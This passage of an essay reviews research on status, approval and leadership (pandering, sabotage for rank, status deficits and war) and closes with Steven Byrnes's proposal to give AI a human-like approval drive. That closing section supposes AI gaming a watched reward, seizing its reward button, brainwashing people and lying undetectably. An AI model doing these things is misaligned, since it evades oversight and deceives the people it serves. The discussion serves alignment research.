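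In most of these experiments, the choice that would earn a leader respect would also help the group. As head of her department, the surgeon from the first section might pass the same test by promoting the best young surgeon and sharing what she knows. But suppose she also has to close a ward that her staff love and she considers unsafe.

Case, Bae and Maner studied this kind of conflict in *To Lead or to Be Liked* (2018) by comparing decisions that subordinates would see with decisions that stayed private. Prestige-minded leaders kept to their first judgement in private, but went against it and followed the group's opinion when subordinates could see the decision. Maner and Case had already described this pattern in their review.

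The difference between prestige-minded leaders' public and private decisions suggests that they followed the group to avoid disapproval. Following the group can also be sensible, since the staff may know more about the ward than the surgeon does. But the group's opinion is just as informative when the decision is private, so leaders who followed it for that reason should have done so in private too.

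Pandering, which resembles what AI researchers call sycophancy in chatbots, differs from abuse of position. The leader who gives the best worker a stopwatch harms the group to keep control of it, while a leader who panders gives people what they ask for and may harm them without taking anything. A strong wish for admiration can therefore make the first kind of harm less likely and the second more likely in the same person. Nobody has shown which harms groups more. Maner and Case suspect that prestige-minded leaders would also struggle to lay off staff or give honest criticism, but they had not tested this when they wrote their review.

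Making decisions public led prestige-minded leaders to pander, which makes publicity less attractive as a remedy for corrupt leadership. Maner told Kellogg Insight that leaders might behave less corruptly if they knew that their decisions were public and could cost them support. That may work on a dominance-minded leader who wants to suppress a rival's talent.

Letting people judge leaders later, once the results are known, may help. Hamilton wanted presidents to serve a fairly long term partly so that the public could see how their policies worked before deciding whether to reelect them. Maner similarly suggests that companies guarantee managers' jobs for two or three years, followed by a period in which they can lose them. Under either arrangement, the surgeon could close the ward and still hope for her colleagues' admiration after the number of infections fell. Delayed judgment would help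 less with decisions whose benefits are invisible or take decades to appear.

Hamilton also doubted that a ban on re-election would make presidents more independent. A president who knows he must soon return to private life may be less willing to make enemies, because he will have to face them without the protection of office. On this view, a leader who cannot run again can still pander.

### Power without respect

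Some people in authority, like the official who issues building permits, get very little admiration. In *The destructive nature of power without status*, Fast, Halevy and Galinsky (2012) expected such people to treat others badly because lacking respect is unpleasant and threatening, and power makes people freer to act on what they feel.

Vice's *The danger of a guard clerk or middle manager* describes an experiment on students who expected to do a business exercise with a fellow student. The researchers randomly assigned them the high-status role of "Idea Producer" or the low-status role of "Worker", and gave power to only some of the students in each role. Each student then chose activities for their partner from a list of ten, some more humiliating than others. The students with power but low status chose more demeaning activities, such as barking like a dog.

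The students got their roles by chance, so the result concerns the role rather than personality. Halevy drew the same lesson from a later study of conflict at work, which Stanford Graduate School of Business (2016) summarises. He advises companies not to give people a lot of control over others in jobs that carry little respect.

This complicates the idea that a drive for approval restrains people with power. If Fast and colleagues are right about the cause, the students behaved badly partly because they disliked being looked down on. Someone who didn't care what others thought would have had less to resent. The threat of losing respect also has little effect on someone who has none. Hamilton's ambitious president is in a similar position when his last term runs out, because good conduct can no longer get him what he wants.

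The experiment is easy to over-interpret. A researcher who hands students a list that includes barking like a dog more or less tells them that humiliation is acceptable, and the students may have found it funny. The permit official might also get more respect by being helpful, but a student in a single exercise had no time to try that.

In five experiments published in 2012, Steven Blader and Ya-Ru Chen studied how being respected affects the way people treat others. They gave participants a wide range of roles and told them how much power and status their characters had. NYU Stern reports that participants with a greater sense of power treated others less fairly, while those with a greater sense of status treated them more fairly. The explanation is that people with high status wanted to keep it, which depends on what others continue to think of them.

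The researchers assigned participants their power and status, so these results avoid the main weakness of the questionnaire studies. They fit the finding that students with power behaved worst when they lacked respect. But they concern people who already have status and want to keep it, and people still trying to gain it may behave differently. Blader and Chen also suspect that companies make managers less fair by focusing them on budgets and headcount, and could make them fairer by focusing them on what colleagues think of them. NYU Stern presents this as an expectation, not as something they tested in companies. The pandering experiments suggest that such managers might also become reluctant to tell colleagues unwelcome things.

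### Leaders whom nobody can remove

Maner and Case take their results as evidence against the saying that absolute power corrupts. The leaders who sabotaged their groups were the ones who could lose power, and even the leaders most driven by dominance behaved well when their position was secure. If that holds outside the laboratory, making leaders' positions more secure should make them less dangerous.

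That conclusion goes well beyond the experiments. The researchers looked for sabotage of a possible successor, and a leader with no possible successor has no reason for it. A dictator who can't lose office may leave talented officials alone and still rob the treasury. The secure students also had only a few privileges for a short time, with an experimenter in charge of everything else. They didn't have the absolute power that Adams wrote in 1814 "intoxicates alike despots, monarchs, aristocrats, and democrats" (quoted in Liberty Fund's *John Adams on how absolute power intoxicates those who excercise that power*).

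*Leadership and the Psychology of Power*, a theoretical chapter on what it is like to lead, gives a reason to think he was right. It proposes that powerful people become less self-conscious because other people's judgements have fewer consequences for them, and that they pay less attention to social norms that get in the way of their goals. Power should therefore loosen the restraint on anyone who wants approval for what it brings. Someone who wants approval for its own sake would still mind being despised, but frightened subordinates may hide their contempt. Steven Byrnes makes a related point about the flatterers who gather around powerful people.

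Almost none of the experiments test this directly. A proper test would give prestige-minded people a way to profit at others' expense, with no chance of losing their position or being found out. In the pandering research, leaders making private decisions chose between their own judgement and the group's, so the choice didn't set their interests against the group's. The Colombian villagers could take money secretly, but that study measured how much respect they had, not how much they wanted.

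A leader who frightens no one can also become impossible to remove. Ronay, Oostrom and colleagues (2024) found in *Banding together to avoid exploitation* that dominant leaders provoked followers into collective moral opposition, while leaders with prestige did not. This supports Cheng's view that people band together against bullies but not against those they admire.

Hamilton saw this danger too. He imagined a popular president who still wants power when a permanent ban on re-election forces him out of office. He might persuade the people that the ban insults them by stopping them from choosing their favourite again. Hamilton meant this as an argument against the ban, but it is also a problem for his view that elections keep a president honest, since voters who adore a president may help him remove the limits on his power.

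## When people compete for rank itself: sabotage and war

In Maner and Case's experiments, leaders who wanted admiration could earn it by helping their groups. Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2014), in *The Dark Side of Competition for Status*, studied people who could earn only a place in a ranking.

### Paying for first place

The researchers recruited 585 students in Rennes and Lyon and put them in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, the students had two minutes to turn numbers into letters using a key on the screen. The task was deliberately dull, and each booth had two magazines for anyone who preferred to read. Every student got one euro per round, regardless of score. The computer formed new groups after each round.

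Different students worked under different conditions:

- **No ranking.** Students saw only their own score.
- **Ranking.** Students also saw the scores of the other two. Each new group could see how often its members had come first or last before.
- **Padding.** Once they had seen the ranking, students could add up to 20 points to their own score for 5 cents each. The others in the group could see who had done this.
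- **Sabotage.** Students could instead remove up to 20 points from each of the other two, also for 5 cents each. The victims lost no pay and never learned who was responsible.

In some sessions, the student who came first also got a picture of a gold medal, and the one who came last got a donkey hat. The table shows the average scores per round in the sessions without these symbols.

| | Score from work | Final score |
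|---|---|---|
| No ranking | 23.15 | 23.15 |
| Ranking | 28.84 | 28.84 |
| Padding | 28.14 | 28.99 |
| Sabotage | 25.51 | 25.09 |

Students who knew they would see a ranking did about 25% more work, though it brought them no extra money. Most of this gain disappeared when students could also sabotage each other. Saboteurs removed only about 0.4 points per student per round, but students also did 3.3 points less work than with ranking alone, so lower effort accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the loss. Students who had just lost points to a saboteur worked less in the next round.

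About 35% of students paid to sabotage someone at least once, and the same share paid to pad their own score. With medals and donkey hats, 51% paid for sabotage and 41% for padding. Most students did it only occasionally. In a typical round, 7% to 14% paid for sabotage and about 15% for padding. Without medals, those who sabotaged spent an average of 20% of their wage for that round, which they could not earn back.

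The saboteurs mostly chose a student who was tied with them or just above them in the ranking, which suggests they wanted a higher place and weren't simply being nasty. Some also seem to have wanted revenge, because students sabotaged more after losing points themselves, even though they were now in a different group.

Students who sabotaged at least once scored higher on average than those who never did (27.85 against 21.29). Charness and colleagues think that some of those who never sabotaged refused to work hard in such a hostile setting. Or people who care more about rank may both work harder and sabotage more. This would fit John Adams's view that the same passion drives both honest rivalry and envy.

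The experiment shows that some people will harm others for rank alone, but it doesn't show that they want approval. Students who padded their scores were unlikely to impress a group that could see them doing it. They may have hoped to impress the next group, which would see only how often they had come first, or may just have liked winning. The researchers also offered sabotage as an ordinary option on the screen, which may have made it seem like part of the game.

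### Doing well and doing better than others

Two glassblowers, Anna and Bea, each make 10 vases a week. Either can sneak into the other's workshop and break 4 vases, but this takes the time she needs to make 1 of her own. The table shows how many vases each has at the end of the week, with Anna's number first.

| | Bea doesn't sabotage | Bea sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna doesn't sabotage** | 10 and 10 | 6 and 9 |
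| **Anna sabotages** | 9 and 6 | 5 and 5 |

If Anna wants praise for her output, she has no reason to sabotage Bea, because sabotage would leave her with 9 vases instead of 10. If she wants to be ahead of Bea, sabotage gives her a lead of 3 instead of 0. It also helps her if Bea is sabotaging her, since it turns a deficit of 3 into a tie. But Bea can reason the same way. If both sabotage each other, they are still tied, but with 5 vases each instead of 10.

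Most people probably want some of both. Let *w* be the value Anna places on one vase of lead, compared with one vase of her own output. Sabotage costs her 1 vase and adds 3 to her lead, so she will do it if 3*w* > 1, which means that *w* is more than 1/3. If sabotage costs her *c* vases and Bea *d* vases, and *d* is larger than *c*, she will do it if

*w* > *c* / (*d* − *c*).

A fairly small increase in Anna's own losses can make a large difference. If she lost 2 of her own vases by breaking Bea's, she would gain a lead of only 2, and *w* would have to be more than 1. If she lost 4, she would gain no lead.

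People who want praise for good work can all get it. Anna and Bea can both make 12 vases next week, and their customers can praise them both. But they can't both be ahead, however many vases they make. Anna's lead is her output minus Bea's, so whenever it grows, Bea's shrinks by the same amount.

The people who give praise can turn a desire for approval into a desire for rank. According to Davidai (2023), whether people see life as a contest that only some can win depends partly on whether their employer judges them by relative performance. If customers praised only the glassblower who made more vases, Anna would have to make more than Bea to get any praise, even if she had never cared about being ahead.

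### Strong countries that get little respect

Governments compete for standing too, and some political scientists think that this causes wars. Renshon (2016), in *Status Deficits and War*, argues that conflict becomes more likely when a country has less standing than its leaders think it deserves. He calls the gap a *status deficit*. In simplified form,

status deficit = standing expected from the country's strength − standing that others give it.

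Renshon estimates a country's standing from its place in the network of diplomatic ties and compares this with its material strength. He ranks each country among its peers, because leaders care more about their rank there than in the world. A country that is third among its peers in strength but eighth in recognition would have a deficit of five places.

Such a country is like the permit official. *When the Bases of Social Hierarchy Collide* links power without respect to more conflict between colleagues, using surveys and staff records from a large government agency. Raising the status of a powerful job was associated with less conflict, and lowering it with more.

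In *Status Deficits and War*, Renshon finds that countries with larger status deficits are more likely to start wars and smaller armed disputes. He also finds that countries tend to gain standing in the five and ten years after they start or win a conflict, so force can be a rational way to gain respect. His book chapter of the same name examines conflicts ranging from crises to full wars.

*The Past and Future of War* argues that the pursuit of standing is the main cause of war, and that security and wealth are secondary. In its account, the most aggressive states are rising powers that want recognition as great powers and dominant powers that want still more control. Its explanation is that victory in war has historically been the main way to gain international standing.

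These findings fit the idea that a desire for status redirects people into rivalry, but the same wars might have happened for other reasons. A strong country is more likely to win a war, whatever its leaders want from it, and strength is also part of the status deficit. Suppose that a country's tendency to start conflicts is

*a* × strength + *b* × status deficit.

Because the deficit is strength minus standing, this is the same as

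(*a* + *b*) × strength − *b* × standing.

If countries with less diplomatic recognition start more conflicts than equally strong countries with more, strength cannot explain the difference, but several other things could. Leaders of the less recognised countries may resent the lack of respect. Neighbours may withdraw their diplomats from a country because they already expect it to attack, in which case the danger of war causes the low standing. Or a country with few diplomatic ties may also have few allies, and so more reason to fear for its safety.

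Leaders may also care about other countries' opinions because they want security. In their review of research on reputation and status as motives for war, Dafoe, Renshon and Huth (2014) define reputation to include any belief about a country's traits or behaviour. A government might fight over a worthless island so that others will believe it is willing to fight. If it wants this reputation only to deter attacks, it isn't seeking approval for its own sake.

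Germany before the First World War shows how hard it is to tell these motives apart. Renshon uses its policy of *Weltpolitik* ("world policy"), which involved acquiring colonies and building a large navy, as a case study. In a discussion of his book on H-Diplo/ISSF, a network for scholars of diplomacy and security, one reviewer concludes from the case that Germany was trying to influence Britain and France almost exclusively. German leaders valued the respect of these countries most, but Germany was also most likely to fight them, so battleships could serve either to win respect or to prepare for war. Another reviewer focuses on the difference between status and power, one of the hardest problems in this research.

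A laboratory experiment could avoid some of these problems by threatening people's status without threatening their safety. But a game played for small sums of money is very different from a decision to go to war, in which leaders have to consider generals, voters and rivals at home.

If a lack of recognition causes wars, other countries could prevent some wars by granting it. According to the review essay *The Status of Status in World Politics*, Michelle Murray argues that refusing to recognise the claims of rising powers is the main cause of escalating conflict when the balance of power shifts. But if governments grant a country more respect only after it has won a war, they give other ambitious countries a reason to start one.

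### Competing to give more

Rivals can also compete in generosity. Hardy and Van Vugt (2006), in *Giving for Glory in Social Dilemmas*, put 66 students into groups of three and gave each of them 100 pence. They could keep the money or put any part of it into a group fund. The researchers doubled the fund and divided it equally, so a student who contributed *g* pence ended up with

100 − *g* + ⅔ × (total contributions).

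A student got back only two-thirds of a penny for each penny she contributed, but everyone did better if everyone contributed. If one student contributed 100 pence and the others contributed nothing, she would end up with about 67 pence and they would end up with about 167 each.

After the first round, half of the groups found out what each member had given. In these groups, students who had given more received higher ratings for qualities such as effectiveness and suitability as a spokesperson (a correlation of .60). In the other groups, there was no such link (−.13). When asked whom they would choose as leader, 27 of the 33 students in the informed groups named the biggest giver, compared with 12 of 33 in the other groups, about what chance would produce. The biggest givers earned about 20 pence less than the others.

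In the second round, students gave an average of 68 pence in the public groups and 57 pence in the private ones. Hardy and Van Vugt conclude that people compete for status by being generous. But students in the public groups could see each other's contributions, so some may have given more because others had been generous, not because they wanted to impress or outdo anyone.

In another experiment, each of 50 groups of three students shared 500 pence. Each student chose how much to take, and nobody in the group got anything if the total was more than 500. The less a student took, the higher the others rated her status, and the more they wanted her as a partner in a later task. On a seven-point scale, they rated the student who took least 5.8 on average as a possible partner, and the one who took most 3.2. In a third experiment, Hardy and Van Vugt found that people gained more status from giving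 when it cost them more.

Willer explains in *A Status Theory of Collective Action* that people respect someone who contributes to a group because it suggests that she cares about the group and not only about herself. They judge how much she cares partly by how much she gives and partly by how much she could have given, so a small gift from a poor person can earn a lot of respect.

Willer tested the theory in four experiments published in 2009. In the first three, people who contributed more gained higher status and more influence, and others cooperated with them more and gave them more valuable gifts. In the fourth, people who received respect for their contributions then contributed more and thought better of the group. Willer calls this a "virtuous cycle". It may also work in reverse, with people who give little receiving little respect and then giving even less.

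These results are good evidence that approval encourages generosity, but weaker evidence of competition, because a student might give more to earn respect without caring whether anyone else gives less. Hardy and Van Vugt's anthropological examples are clearer evidence of competition. Chiefs on the north-west coast of North America held feasts called potlatches, where they gave away food and luxuries to try to impress neighbouring villages. A chief who wanted to outdo a rival had to give away more than the rival did.

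A desire to be ahead can therefore have different results, depending on what people compete over. Suppose that Anna and Bea each have 10 units of money and give 4 to a village fund. Anna raises her gift to 6 to take the lead, and Bea responds with 7. If they keep outbidding each other, each will eventually give all 10. They will be tied again, as they were after breaking each other's vases, but the fund will have 20 units instead of 8.

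Competitive generosity can also be wasteful. On one Micronesian island, men sometimes fish by torchlight even when other methods would catch fish more efficiently. Torch fishing is difficult and visible from a distance, so it shows off a man's skill and willingness to work. People who compete for status through giving have a reason to choose the most impressive contribution, even if another would help the group more.

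### When rivals give and when they sabotage

Hardy and Van Vugt's students had no way to reduce anyone else's contribution, so they could get ahead only by giving more. The French students could work, but they could also pay to move up by harming others. None of these experiments let people choose between giving more than a rival and sabotaging that rival, so we can't tell from them which most people would prefer. Still, the comparison suggests that the same desire for rank could be useful in one setting and destructive in another.

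A group may choose leaders for qualities other than those it admires. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2011) reports on experiments in which people who needlessly harmed another group lost others' respect but seemed more dominant. Groups choosing a representative for a contest against another group were more likely to elect dominant members than prestigious ones. Livingston, one of the researchers, said in Kellogg Insight's *Nice Guys Finish Last* that generosity makes a person look less tough. A politician might therefore gain office by threatening a neighbouring country, even if voters wouldn't admire the threats in peacetime.

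The evidence about war is also hard to interpret without knowing whose approval leaders want. Leaders who want the approval of their own citizens may start a war to win it, while leaders who want the approval of foreign governments may sign a treaty. A country's status deficit doesn't show whose approval its leaders want most.

Secrecy makes sabotage more attractive to someone who wants a good reputation. The French students could damage a rival's score without anyone finding out, while contributors in the public groups got credit for their gifts. Naming saboteurs might discourage them, but Charness and colleagues did not test this. They note that similar experiments have had mixed results. Some people hold back if they expect retaliation, but victims who know who harmed them can take revenge and start a feud.

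In the sessions with medals, students also padded their scores about as often as they sabotaged others, even though everyone in the group could see the padding. So being seen does not always stop people from cheating. It deters them most when observers care how someone got ahead and the cheater cares what those observers think.

Personal ties seem to help, but only partly. When all three members of a group came from the same school, the French students sabotaged each other less but inflated their own scores more. They still wanted to beat their schoolmates but were less willing to hurt them.

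Rivalry is harder to avoid when top places are limited. Willer treats status as relative, so a group in which everyone gives generously has a larger fund but roughly the same spread of high and low status as one in which everyone gives little. If status works this way, some members of a generous group could still gain by making others look selfish.

Groups can avoid some of this by rewarding everyone who reaches a certain standard. If every French student who decoded 30 letters had received a medal, reducing someone else's score would not have helped anyone earn one. But a student who wanted to be the only person with a medal would still have had a reason to sabotage others. Anderson and Hildreth found that people often prefer a lower status if it puts them above others, which suggests that such rewards would not remove all rivalry.

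Competition also makes sense to people only when they have some hope of moving up. A permit official keeps his authority until someone changes the rules or replaces him, but his colleagues can change their opinion of him in an afternoon. UCLA Anderson Review reports that teams often give status for poor reasons, such as overconfidence, and revise it after they see how well people perform. This gives low-status members an incentive to do good work, but also to make their rivals' work look bad. *Not all inequality is created equal* (Hays and Bendersky, 2015) compares how status and power hierarchies affect competition to move up. If status is easier to gain and lose than power, replacing formal authority with respect could make a group more competitive.

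## A proposal to give AI a human-like approval drive

The designers of an AI could, at least in principle, choose whether to give it the motives that people bring to contests for rank. Steven Byrnes has spent years asking which human motives are worth copying. He thinks a version of the approval drive could help keep a powerful AI from being ruthless, but he sees several ways a straightforward copy would go wrong.

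Byrnes's proposal concerns a hypothetical "brain-like" AI that learns by reinforcement learning, as he believes the human brain does. A *reward function* scores what happens, and the learner comes to want whatever has led to high scores. Hunger and pain are parts of the human reward function. Programmers write a machine's reward function and can include anything they can express in code. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes imagines that someone has built a powerful and ruthless AI of this kind and asks him what reward function to use instead. Today's language models fit this scenario poorly, because they learn largely by imitating people and pick up some approval-seeking habits that way.

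### How another person's pleasure becomes a reward

Byrnes traces much of human social life to four rewards. The one you feel depends on whether the other person seems like a friend or an enemy and whether they are thinking about you.

| | They are thinking about something else | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: their happiness feels good | Approval Reward: their pleasure in you feels good |
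| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: their suffering feels good | Provocation Reward: annoying them feels good |

He thinks the brain produces all four in much the same way. Suppose a colleague called Zoe walks up and looks you in the eye.

1. Inborn detectors for faces, voices and eye contact register that a person is there.
2. For a fraction of a second, your attention leaves the sensations of your own body. Any feeling that your brain represents at that moment belongs to your picture of Zoe.
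3. A part of the brain that has learned to recognise your own pleasure responds to the pleasure you see in her.
4. Because the detectors are active, your brain treats this pleasure as hers.
5. If Zoe is a friend, her pleasure feels good to you and her displeasure feels bad. If she is an enemy, it is the other way round. Either effect is stronger if the meeting feels important.

In simplified form,

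reward = friendliness × importance × the other person's apparent pleasure,

where friendliness is negative for an enemy. You may like your neighbour and your boss equally, but if meetings with your boss feel three times as important, her annoyance hurts three times as much. Byrnes used to think that people crave admiration mainly from those they admire. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he changes his mind and puts the weight on importance, so a boss whom you only mildly admire can still affect you strongly.

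The desire for approval arises from the five steps, although none of them mentions it, because people who look you in the eye or say hello are usually thinking about you at that moment. So you are most sensitive to Zoe's feelings when they are about you, and you learn to want her to like you.

Imagining Zoe's approval can be rewarding even when she isn't there. Byrnes explains this in the same way as a fear of spiders. Someone with that fear gets jittery when told a spider is behind them, because the brain has learned which thoughts go with spiders and reacts to those thoughts too. Likewise, after enough real encounters with Zoe, just thinking of her being pleased brings a weaker version of the reward. People can imagine approval at any time, and Byrnes guesses that most do so thousands of times a day without noticing. When someone important to him praises one of his blog posts, he feels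 an urge to reread it, and he suspects that he is imagining that person enjoying each paragraph.

### Credit, norms and pride

Approval Reward most directly makes people want credit and dread blame. These motives make people helpful, but also lead them to sugar-coat bad news and pretend not to have noticed a problem. Prestige-seeking is similar, except that the admiration doesn't depend on any particular favour. Some theorists treat prestige as the real goal and everything else as a means to it. Byrnes thinks that someone who delivers good news enjoys the recipient's happiness immediately, and that any rise in the recipient's esteem for them is a bonus. He considers this a minor dispute, since both accounts predict much the same behaviour.

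People also adopt the norms of those whose opinions they care about. A 13-year-old, for example, copies 17-year-olds and ignores 40-year-olds. Someone who rebels against one group's norms is usually following another group's.

On this theory, pride is the pleasure of imagining an audience's approval. A teenager whose friends like baggy jeans enjoys a little of their approval when he puts on a pair alone in his bedroom. He enjoys some more when he mocks a stranger's skinny jeans, because he imagines his friends laughing. The same audience affects which of his wishes he regards as his own. If his friends admire readers, he will think of reading in bed as what he really wants and of a walk as a sign of restlessness. He will regard the walk as his real wish, and reading as a bad habit, if they admire people who spend time outdoors instead.

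Mocking skinny jeans impresses his friends only if they already take it as a sign of good taste. Approval can therefore keep a custom of punishment going, but something else must have started it. Byrnes proposes that punishment began with ordinary conflicts of interest. For example, two sisters who want different dinners get in each other's way and get angry. Everyone learns from such quarrels that people attack those who threaten what they value. After that, anyone can show devotion to a norm by getting angry at someone who breaks it. Byrnes hasn't worked out in detail how one sister comes to feel like an enemy to the other.

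Norm enforcement is a large part of his case that approval restrains power. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he argues that checks and balances alone could never keep police officers, judges and soldiers from conspiring to enrich themselves. He says honest institutions survive because up to 99% of people (the figure is a guess) take pride in following the rules and will go to some trouble to punish those who don't. The villagers in the Colombian experiment rarely paid to punish each other, but the game involved no particular offence to punish and no audience to impress.

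In the eighteenth century, Adam Smith described something close to what Byrnes calls pride. Smith wrote in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* that people want "not only to be loved, but to be lovely", by which he meant deserving of love. They likewise want to deserve praise, even if nobody gives it. A pianist who wanted only praise would rather win applause for a recording that someone else secretly made than play superbly in an empty house, but one who wanted to deserve praise would choose the empty house. Byrnes's theory can explain that choice, because an imagined listener knows about the fraud.

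Smith and Byrnes differ over where the wish to deserve praise comes from. Smith denied that it comes entirely from the love of praise. Byrnes thinks it grows mostly out of the reward for actual approval, so a person's standards come from whomever they want to impress. A pickpocket's apprentice could feel proud of a clean theft that nobody saw. Smith would say that the apprentice is wrong about what deserves praise. Smith's version would be safer in an AI, but Byrnes doesn't know how to turn a complicated idea in ordinary language, such as "whatever truly deserves praise", into a goal for a brain-like AI.

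### A circuit that nobody has found

Neuroscientists have not identified the brain circuit this theory requires. Byrnes expects it to be among small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain that also regulates hunger. He suspects that "friend" and "enemy" correspond to two groups of neurons that suppress each other, as the neurons for hunger and fullness do, but he doesn't know where they are.

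His confidence varies from step to step. He is sure that the brain has inborn detectors for other people and that it learns to predict its own reactions. He is fairly confident about the brief shift of attention that lets you read someone else's feelings. He calls the specific social drives speculative and "oversimplified at best". In the abstract of the preprint version, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), he offers only "to sketch an answer".

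Animal experiments offer a little support. Rats will free another rat from a trap, but only if they feel friendly towards it, which is what Sympathy Reward would produce. Byrnes himself points out a simpler explanation, that rats may just like the sound of a happy squeak. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* also treats approval as a reward, but its argument is about how cultures pass on norms, so it can't show which cells are responsible.

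The theory is also hard to test by watching people. If one circuit produces both compassion and the wish for admiration, people with a lot of one should have a lot of the other. Byrnes's impression is that the two vary fairly independently, which he explains by differences in what triggers the circuit. Someone who reacts strongly only to being looked at or spoken to will learn to care mainly about what others think of them, whereas someone who reacts to a distant voice will learn to care how others feel in general. He may be right, but if the theory can fit either pattern, observing one of them doesn't support it. One reader of Byrnes's essay similarly objected to his claim that people who save up for a car are mostly enjoying their pride in the plan. The reader couldn't see what approval would fail to explain if it could explain that.

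The proposal could still work even if its theory of the brain is partly wrong, because designers only need a reward that works in a machine. But the best reason to expect it to work is that something similar already works in people, and that reason depends on the theory being right.

### Would any good planner want status?

An agent might seek approval without a special reward for it. Admirers offer help and forgive mistakes, so they are useful to a planner with almost any long-term goal, just as money is. If people seek status for this reason, Helvétius was roughly right, and Approval Reward isn't needed to explain their behavior.

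Byrnes thinks the wish for approval is inborn. In his replies to readers of *6 reasons*, he points out that it appears early in life and that people can't stop caring about others' admiration even when it will make no further difference to them. He also argues that if people wanted approval only for its benefits, they would have those benefits in mind, as someone driving to a restaurant has the food in mind. But someone who blushes at a stranger's remark isn't thinking about the long-term benefits of a good reputation, so the remark itself must be unpleasant.

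He accepts that approval is useful and that this is probably why evolution made it pleasant. He compares the pleasure of approval to pain. People who can't feel pain are often very careless with their bodies, even though they know that injuries will harm them later. Foresight alone doesn't keep them safe, so it probably isn't enough to protect people's friendships either.

Another reader suggested that an intelligent AI might develop the same habits by itself, because nobody can foresee whose help they will need. A traveller who tips well at a restaurant he will never visit again is following a sensible rule, since the waiter might save his life that evening. Byrnes replies that clever agents learn when to drop such rules. He used to wear boots in the snow as a rule, but now that he understands what they are for, he sometimes leaves them at home. An AI that valued approval only as a resource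 would likewise stop being kind once it no longer needed anyone's help.

Status has also become a test case in the debate about whether people can give AI the goals they intend. Evolution favours genes that leave many copies, but people don't want that above all and happily use contraception, which seems a bad sign for AI designers. However, many people do pursue status with all their intelligence. They plan careers over decades in professions that didn't exist when the human brain evolved, and compete for reputation on internet forums where they never see each other's faces. If evolution could make people plan so well for something as abstract as status, perhaps engineers could make AI pursue a better goal just as well.

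Critics answer that evolution was never aiming at status, and that calling status its target means choosing the target after seeing the result. The word is also loose enough to explain opposite choices. A man who spends the evening with friends could be said to be improving his standing among them, and if he works late instead, he could be said to be after a promotion. Byrnes doubts that people need any concept of status. A boy may want to sit with the popular children at lunch and dream of film stardom at dinner without connecting the two. On Byrnes's account, the boy needs only a reward for feeling that others like him and a general ability to learn what produces that feeling.

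How people respond to flattering machines could help decide between the two explanations. An AI companion that praises its user all day gives him no standing with other people and no useful allies. Someone who wants status only as a resource should soon lose interest, while someone who wants to feel liked could become addicted, a possibility Byrnes takes seriously.

### Why rewarding good behaviour is not enough

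Suppose a programmer watches a household robot and secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices it following the rules. Byrnes argues in *6 reasons* that the robot would develop a "desire to be noticed following the rules" instead of taking pride in the rules. She would reward obedience that she saw and disobedience that she mistook for obedience, but the robot would get nothing for behaving well when she wasn't watching. If she pressed the button openly, the robot might come to want the button itself and eventually take it from her.

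Some arithmetic shows the problem. Say that the robot gets 1 point when she sees it follow a rule and loses 1 when she sees it break one, and that she is watching with probability *q*. Breaking the rule also brings some benefit, *g*. On average, obedience earns *q* and disobedience earns *g* − *q*, so the robot does better by breaking the rule if

*g* > 2*q*.

The benefit has to be worth more than 1 point if she watches half the time, but only more than 0.02 points if she watches 1% of the time.

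Now suppose that the robot also feels ashamed when it breaks the rule, whether or not she is watching, and that the shame costs it *p* points. It then breaks the rule only if

*g* > 2*q* + *p*.

The proposal depends on whether *p* stays large when *q* falls towards zero.

Approval Reward can supply this extra term because it responds to thoughts, while the programmer's button responds only to what she can see. A person's friends can't read his mind either, but his own reward system in effect has access to his thoughts, and it makes him uncomfortable as soon as he pictures their reaction.

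For this to work, an AI would need concepts that correspond to human feelings, and its reward function would have to be able to find them. Byrnes suggests letting the AI watch a lot of video until it can predict people's emotions, then searching its network for the relevant concepts and labelling them. A complete model of human emotions would make the labelling easier, but nobody has one yet. The AI would also need to pay attention to people and talk with them, so that it could solve someone's problem and hear "great!"

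### Which human motives to leave out

Byrnes would keep the human rewards for sympathy and approval but try to leave out both of the enemy rewards, which programmers could do by making the AI see everyone as a friend. He argues that sympathy for victims and ordinary planning would still be enough for the AI to stand up to bullies. But step 3 above relies on the AI's own feelings, and an AI that never felt spite might fail to recognise it in others. He therefore allows that designers might have to include a little spite, perhaps only during training.

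Sympathy alone would be dangerous. An AI that wanted only to make people feel good might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. Most people would hate that idea, and Byrnes proposes Approval Reward to make the AI care that they would.

Byrnes would also leave out the motive behind dominance, which *Neuroscience of human social instincts* attributes to a separate "drive to feel feared". He thinks that other people excite sociopaths very little, which would weaken their Approval Reward and their wish for prestige, but he says that some sociopaths may still have a strong wish to dominate. Maner's research only partly supports separating the two motives, because they went with different behaviour but usually occurred together.

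An AI without a drive to feel feared would not enjoy frightening people, but it could still threaten them if threats helped with some other goal. It could also compete for admiration, as people do. Byrnes lists status-seeking among the traits an AI probably shouldn't have, yet in his theory prestige-seeking comes from the reward he wants to keep.

### When the AI is stronger than its approvers

Byrnes went back and forth for a long time on whether approval could restrain something much more powerful than the people whose approval it wants. In the *Notes*, he presents the arguments as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist.

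The pessimist first argues that a very powerful AI that wanted as much admiration as possible would not have to earn it. It could brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so they could adore it more intensely than anyone can now.

Shame may be no more reliable. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures someone catching him, and this stops him because getting caught is at least faintly plausible. A much more intelligent AI could think of lies that nobody would ever detect, so it might never picture being caught. In the robot example, *p* would shrink along with *q*. A drive for approval would then produce cooperation among people who can catch and shame one another, but it would not protect them from an AI they could not catch.

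The optimist replies that pride works differently from a wish for admiration. An AI can plan to win future admiration, and power helps with such plans, whereas pride is a feeling about what one is doing now. Some people try to act as Jesus or a cartoon character would want, but they don't plan to brainwash the character. The pessimist objects that a few people do write stories in which their hero compliments them, but the optimist thinks this is too rare to matter.

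The optimist also argues that Byrnes resists lying because he takes pride in being honest and correct and is afraid of failing by that standard. Byrnes dreads exposure even when the other person wouldn't much mind the lie. Yet he is willing to annoy people by disagreeing with them in public when he is confident he is right, so their displeasure can't be the main thing that restrains him. An AI that was only afraid of getting caught would wait until it had a safer plan.

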